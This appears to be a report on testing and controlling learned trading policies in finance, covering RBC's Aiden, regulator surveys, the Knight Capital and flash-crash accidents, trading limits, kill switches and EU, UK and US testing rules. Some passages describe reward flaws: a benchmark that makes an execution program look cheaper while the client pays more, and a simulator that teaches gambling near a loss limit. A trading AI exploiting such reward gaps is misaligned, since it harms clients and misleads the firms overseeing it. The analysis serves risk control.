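Suppose a policy is equally likely to gain or lose $1,000 each day, so its true average profit is zero. The firm plans a two-day trial but stops after the first day if the policy has lost money. Half of such trials stop there, with an average loss of $1,000 a day. A quarter gain on both days, averaging $1,000 a day, and a quarter gain and then lose, averaging zero. The completed trials therefore show an average profit of $500 a day, even though the true average is zero. If the firm averages these figures across all trials, including the stopped ones, it gets a loss of $250 a day.

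So a firm that looks only at surviving policies will overrate them, and it will also discard some good policies that had a bad start. Pooling every day from every trial removes the bias in this example, because the total profit is zero on average. A firm with only one trial can't do this, but it can judge a surviving policy only on results from after the decision to keep it. It can also keep running a stopped policy without sending its orders, to see whether the losses would have continued.

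Xu and colleagues recommend recording stopping decisions along with every configuration tried, and this applies to contests too. If Alpha Arena's first season had ended on 27 October, its two leaders would have gained more than 100 per cent. A week later, their gains were 22 and 5 per cent. Fixing the end date in advance doesn't remove the luck of timing, but it prevents the organiser from choosing the date based on the results. ThinkAdvisor suggests that trading contests may tend to be short because most of the models lose money. If organisers end them for that reason, the average contest will make the models look worse than they are, as the stopped trials do in the example.

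## Systems in use, trading accidents and supervisors' tests

Firms rarely publish what happens after a learned policy passes its live trial and goes into regular use. Outsiders have to rely on descriptions by the firms that sell such systems and on surveys by supervisors. These show a few learned policies in use, mostly with a narrow choice of actions. Supervisors also require tests, but mainly to find out whether a program could disrupt the market, so a program can pass them all and still lose its owner's money.

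### RBC's Aiden and other deployed policies

The Canadian bank RBC uses a learned policy called Aiden to execute clients' share orders. A client asks the bank to buy or sell a number of shares within a set time, and Aiden controls how quickly it trades. According to RBC Borealis, Aiden picks a level of aggressiveness at each step, from crossing the spread, which executes part of the order at once, to doing nothing or cancelling its waiting orders. Separate software turns that choice into limit orders with specific prices and sizes. Aiden's several hundred inputs describe the market, its own recent behaviour and the number of shares left to trade.

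With so few actions, the bank can check in advance which orders each level produces. It still has to test sequences of choices, since a policy that crosses the spread at every step can be expensive even if each order is reasonable.

Aiden's reward compares the price it gets with a benchmark, such as the volume-weighted average price of all trades in the period. If 10,000 shares trade at 100.00 and 30,000 at 100.20, that average is 100.15, and a program that buys at 100.13 beats it by 2 cents. If the program's own buying raises every price by 5 cents, it pays 100.18 and the benchmark becomes 100.20. The program still appears to save 2 cents, although the client pays 5 cents more per share.

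A benchmark set when the order arrives would include that cost. RBC launched a second algorithm, Aiden Arrival, in 2022, according to RBC Borealis' *About Aiden*. The trade article *RBC eyes AI to bolster FX and rates algos* describes an arrival-price algorithm in the Aiden suite and reports that the bank plans to use the same technology for currencies and interest-rate products.

RBC trained Aiden in a simulated market, using a method that limits how much each update can change the policy. With a typical limit of 20 per cent, if the policy takes an action 10 per cent of the time, that update doesn't reward raising the share above 12 per cent. This makes training more stable, but twelve 20 per cent increases in a row would still raise the share to almost 90 per cent.

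All of this is RBC's own account, and the bank's technical description gives no trading results. It is also unclear how much Aiden learns after launch. RBC says Aiden learns from its experiences in the market and adjusts in real time. Finextra's *RBC launches AI-guided electronic trading platform* repeats the bank's claim that Aiden doesn't need continuous re-coding. A fixed policy can also respond to new conditions, because its inputs change. If RBC also updates the policy using the results of clients' orders, it has to retest the new versions, and clients may be paying for some of the learning.

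JPMorgan's earlier paper *Idiosyncrasies and challenges of data driven learning in electronic trading* (Bacoyannis et al., 2018) reported that the bank was already running the second generation of a similar system, a learned program for placing limit orders, also with a restricted set of actions. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has also approved a product from the Nasdaq exchange based on reinforcement learning, according to LiquidityFinder, a finance website. The product adjusts how many milliseconds a particular type of order must wait before it can trade.

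### Learned forecasts and learned policies

Learned price forecasts are much better documented than learned policies. In 2022, the Dutch financial regulator, the AFM, examined trading algorithms at firms that trade very quickly with their own money. Its study, *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms*, found that 80 to 100 per cent of these firms' share and futures algorithms used machine learning, but none used reinforcement learning. The study covered only four firms, according to the AFM's *Proprietary traders make large-scale use of machine learning in trading algorithms*, so its findings can't be assumed to hold for the whole industry.

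In these programs, the learned part predicted a price, often from hundreds or thousands of inputs, and ordinary code acted on the prediction. For example, the code might buy at 100.01 whenever the predicted price was above 100.03.

A forecast is easier to test than a policy. A firm too small to affect the price can compare each forecast with the price recorded a second later, without records of the actions a new policy would take. It still has to find out whether orders based on the forecasts would fill, because a generally accurate forecast can lose money if the orders fill mainly when it is wrong.

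More recent surveys cover more firms but give less detail about the methods those firms use. In late 2025, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, received survey responses from 728 firms. Its report, *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026), counts 836 uses of AI, only ten of them in algorithmic trading and three in high-frequency trading. It doesn't report reinforcement learning separately.

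Those low counts may miss much of the activity. Chmiel (2026) notes in *Finance Firms Keep 87% of AI Use Cases Internal* that the survey was voluntary and asked each firm for no more than three main uses, so a firm could list document drafting, coding and translation but leave out its trading program. Only eight respondents were in the Netherlands, where several large proprietary traders are based, while 135 were in Malta.

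The AFM's *AI in the Dutch Asset Management Sector* (2026) reports that up to 75 per cent of large managers and proprietary traders use AI or plan to within a year, but this figure covers AI of any kind. *AI in Trading* (2026), based on what practitioners told the Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body, reports that AI most often supplies an input, such as a price forecast, to a larger system that does not use AI to place orders. The AFM's *AI in Capital Markets* (2026) reports that fully autonomous trading agents are not widespread. Learned forecasts are therefore common, and some firms use learned policies to execute orders, but these surveys don't show how many firms do so.

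### Accidents with fixed programs

The best-documented trading accidents involved programs with fixed rules. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, had new order-routing software on seven of its eight servers. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, the eighth still contained an old, unused function, which incoming orders accidentally triggered. The function no longer counted the shares it had already traded, so it kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than four million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million.

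Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where these positions collected, but no automatic control enforced it. The account ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares bought and $3.15 billion sold short, together more than 3,000 times the limit. Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but the firm didn't treat such emails as alerts. Staff later removed the new software from the seven working servers, which activated the old function there too.

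In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, a large fund's selling program worked as the fund had instructed. US regulators found that the fund had used it to sell 75,000 share-index futures, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. When fast traders began passing the contracts back and forth, volume rose and the program sold faster. If volume rose from 10,000 contracts a minute to 30,000, the target would rise from 900 to 2,700, even if nobody wanted to hold more contracts. Futures prices stopped falling after an automatic five-second pause in trading.

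The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found that in May 2022 a Citigroup trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went to an execution algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. The software had let the trader dismiss a long list of warnings without reading them all.

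None of these programs had learned its policy, so the accidents don't show how often learned policies fail. But learned policies can go wrong in similar ways. A firm can install the right policy with the wrong version of the code that prepares its inputs, and the policy might then receive prices in cents instead of dollars. Going back to an older version can also make things worse, as it did at Knight. And a program rewarded for matching market volume could learn the rule the fund's program followed in 2010.

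Once Knight's engineers found the old function, they could delete it, but a learned policy may have no single faulty instruction to remove. The firm would then have to retrain or replace the policy and check that the new version hasn't developed another fault.

In April 2025 a false post about a pause in US tariffs swung the S&P 500 share index from a loss of 4.7 per cent to a gain of 3.4 per cent within minutes. The AFM uses this as an example of trading models reacting together to bad information, but it doesn't identify the programs or show that any used a learned policy. Learned programs did lose real money in the public contests of 2025 and 2026, but the organisers had provided that money for an experiment.

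### How trading limits work

A firm can limit the damage from a bad policy without knowing what is wrong with it. In a typical system, the policy sends each order to a separate gateway, which checks it against fixed limits before passing it to the exchange. The FMSB points out that these controls sit outside the AI, so a fault in the policy doesn't disable them. The settings below are examples for a market maker trading a $100 share.

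| Control | Example setting | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Price band | Reject orders more than 2% from the last trade | Orders that move the price 1% at a time |
| Order size | Reject orders for more than 500 shares | Thousands of small orders |
| Message limit | At most 100 messages a second | A slower stream of bad orders |
| Repeat limit | Stop after 50 automatic repeats until a person restarts the program | Losses during the first 50 |
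| Position limit | Hold at most 10,000 shares | A price jump while the position is open |
| Loss limit | Stop after losing $20,000 in a day | Smaller losses every day |
| Kill switch | Cancel all waiting orders | The inventory that remains |

ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) distinguishes hard blocks, which traders can't override by themselves, from soft blocks, which warn traders but let them continue. Firms must have hard blocks. ESMA also expects size limits to cover both the original order and the pieces an algorithm splits it into. If a program is given an order for 10,000 shares and sends 500 at a time, a limit of 500 on each piece won't stop it from buying 50,000.

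The price band in the table moves with the market. After ten trades that each raise the price by 1 per cent, the price is up 10.5 per cent, yet every order was within the band. The firm can catch this by adding a second band around an older price, such as the price 30 minutes earlier.

A daily loss limit misses slow losses. Suppose the market maker gets 5,000 fills of 100 shares a day and loses an average of 1 cent a share after the price moves. It loses about $5,000 a day, which is well within the limit but adds up to $1.25 million over 250 days. A limit of $20,000 over any five days would stop it on the fourth day.

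Tight loss limits also stop good policies. If a policy earns $2,000 on an average day with a standard deviation of $15,000, and its daily results are roughly normally distributed, it will lose more than $20,000 on about 7 per cent of days. A policy that loses $5,000 on average, with the same standard deviation, will do so on about 16 per cent of days. A single breach of a $20,000 limit is therefore only weak evidence that a policy is bad. The firm may still be right to stop trading, since it can't tell at the time whether the loss will grow.

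A loss limit also cannot guarantee the price at which the firm gets out. If the limit is $20,000 and the firm holds 10,000 shares, it loses $50,000 when the price drops from $100 to $95 between trades. To keep the loss from such a drop within the limit, it can hold no more than 4,000 shares.

### The cost of stopping

A kill switch cancels waiting orders and may block new ones, but it doesn't sell the inventory. Suppose the switch leaves the firm with 10,000 shares worth $1 million, equal to 4 per cent of a normal day's volume. If the shares have a daily volatility of 2 per cent, the square-root law with an amplitude of 0.5 implies that selling them in pieces will move the price by about 0.2 per cent and cost up to $2,000. Keeping them for a day exposes the firm to a change in their value with a standard deviation of $20,000.

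The firm is most likely to use the switch in a turbulent market, when selling the shares costs more and holding them is riskier. If volatility has risen to 8 per cent, the same calculation gives a selling cost of up to $8,000 and a standard deviation of $80,000 for holding the shares.

Stopping trading at the wrong moment can also increase risk. A market maker might buy shares and then sell futures to protect itself against a fall in the whole market. If the switch acts between the two trades, it blocks the futures sale and leaves the firm fully exposed to such a fall. A better procedure would block orders that increase risk but still allow a person or a simple, separately tested program to reduce it.

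A learned policy can respond badly to the limits themselves. If it never had an order rejected in training, it may keep resending a rejected order until it reaches the message limit. The simulator should therefore include the gateway and its rejections.

Training can also make a policy gamble near a loss limit. Suppose the policy has lost $19,000 and can take a bet that gains or loses $10,000 with equal probability, so the bet's true average profit is zero. If the simulator ends the session at a loss of $20,000 and ignores any loss beyond that, losing the bet appears to cost only $1,000. The bet then seems to earn an average of $4,500, and the policy learns to take it. To prevent this, the simulator has to record the full loss, including any amount beyond the limit.

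### Tests that the rules require

In the EU, the regulation RTS 6 sets requirements for investment firms that use trading algorithms. Before launching an algorithm, a firm has to check that it works correctly with the exchange's systems, test it in an environment separate from live trading, and set limits on its orders, positions, instruments and trading venues. After launch, the firm has to monitor it in real time and be able to cancel all its orders at once. The firm must also review all its algorithms and controls every year.

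RTS 6 also requires a stress test, which ESMA describes as a test of capacity. The firm's systems have to withstand twice their highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. If the busiest minute had 50,000 messages, the firm tests with 100,000. The test can show that the software won't freeze under heavy traffic, but not whether the policy would lose money in those conditions.

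The UK kept its own version of RTS 6 after leaving the EU. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments* reports a proposal to change two related rules by moving RTS 7, which covers trading venues, into the FCA's rulebook and revoking RTS 8, which covers market-making agreements. The FCA expects to publish its final policy in the first half of 2027.

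The US market access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, applies to brokers that send orders to an exchange or give customers access to one. They must have controls that reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, appear to have the wrong price or size, or appear to be duplicates. Brokers must control these checks themselves and review them every year. The SEC's case against Knight was its first under this rule. The rule covers orders from a learned policy like any others, but it doesn't require brokers to show that the policy makes good decisions.

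These rules mainly protect customers, brokers and markets from faulty orders. A market maker may lose $5,000 a day without causing any of the problems they are meant to prevent, so the firm needs its own tests of profitability as well as those the rules require.

### The FCA's review of ten firms

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (August 2025) examined how ten firms of different sizes that trade with their own money carry out such tests. All ten had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market, and many placed these controls on an internal server that orders could not bypass. Firms introduced new algorithms slowly, starting with small trades that staff examined closely. Some applied the same scrutiny when they moved an algorithm to a new market after years of use elsewhere.

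The quality of simulation testing varied more. Some firms used invented crises, some used turbulent periods from the past, and others used both. The better firms quickly added new market shocks to their test data. At other firms, the simulations were unsophisticated or didn't appear to cover a wide range of conditions. Firms that used another company's algorithms relied on that company's simulation tests, and some didn't understand well how it had developed them.

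Some firms also focused their tests on whether the software worked and looked for misconduct mainly after trading. This is risky for a learned policy because training may have produced a manipulative strategy that nobody programmed. Post-trade surveillance can detect that strategy only after the firm has used it in a real market.

The review is limited as evidence because the FCA mostly describes "some" or "many" firms instead of giving numbers, and it doesn't separate learned policies from other algorithms. The FCA reviewed documents and met firms but doesn't report running its own tests on their algorithms. Where appropriate, it asked firms for attestations, which are formal confirmations that they would make progress. It asked two firms for these, according to the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

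### Policies that change after testing

RTS 6 requires new tests when a firm makes a material change to an algorithm. This requirement is fairly easy to apply when a programmer rewrites a rule, but harder when a policy keeps learning and may change a little every day. ESMA's briefing says a firm should consider new tests after changes such as retraining. It also warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that the firm never tests.

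Suppose a firm retests its policy only if the latest version's quotes differ from the previous day's by more than 1 cent. If retraining moves the quotes 0.2 cents in the same direction every day, after 50 days they will be 10 cents away from the tested version's without having triggered a test. Comparing each version with the last one tested would trigger a test on the sixth day.

The average difference between two versions of a policy can hide the most dangerous changes. If a new version changes its quotes by 50 cents in only one situation out of 1,000, such as the last minute before an announcement, the average change is 0.05 cents. A firm can keep a fixed set of dangerous situations, run every new version through them and look at the largest change.

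One run per situation isn't enough if the policy chooses some actions at random, as Aiden does. If such a policy has a 1 per cent chance of sending a harmful order in a given situation, the firm needs about 300 runs of that situation for a 95 per cent chance of seeing that order at least once.

A policy that hasn't changed can also become dangerous when the market changes. ESMA expects firms to retest their trading limits after a major change in market conditions that could make those limits ineffective. The briefing's examples of reasons to retest the algorithm itself are mostly changes made by the firm, such as new code, new instruments or retraining. A large change in the market is an equally good reason to retest a learned policy.

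Supervisors and firms disagree about how well a firm must understand its policy. Most firms in the AFM's earlier study thought it was enough to monitor what an algorithm does. The FMSB also favours monitoring outputs, because explanations of complex models have practical limits. The AFM replies that if an algorithm seems to have disrupted trading, the firm must be able to explain whether the algorithm's behaviour was legitimate. ESMA says algorithms should be explainable, but CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* notes that many AI tools may not be.

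Monitoring is enough to block an order for too many shares, but not to predict whether a strange series of permitted orders will happen again. A firm can investigate such a series by rerunning the policy's decisions and changing one input at a time, provided it has stored the exact version of the policy, its inputs and any random numbers it used. For example, if the policy stops buying when its inventory is set to zero, that suggests the inventory level contributed to the original orders. This is much harder if the policy changes after every trade and the firm keeps only the latest version.

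The EU's AI Act adds little here. ESMA notes that it does not currently treat algorithmic trading as high-risk, though the EU reviews its list of high-risk uses every year. The FMSB argues that existing principles for managing models are a sound basis for AI, and that risk depends more on the task than on the technique. This argument is reasonable for a learned forecast that feeds fixed code, but less convincing for a policy that keeps learning, because the firm may have tested a different version from the one that is trading.

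A firm can avoid this problem by keeping the live policy fixed while a copy learns from new data, and replacing the live policy only after the copy passes its tests. If testing takes two weeks, the policy in use will always be at least two weeks behind the latest data. The firm could instead let the live policy keep learning but require its quotes to stay within 2 cents of the tested version's. This lets the policy adapt sooner, but the firm has to test sequences of quotes across the whole permitted range, because a series of small changes could still build up a large position.
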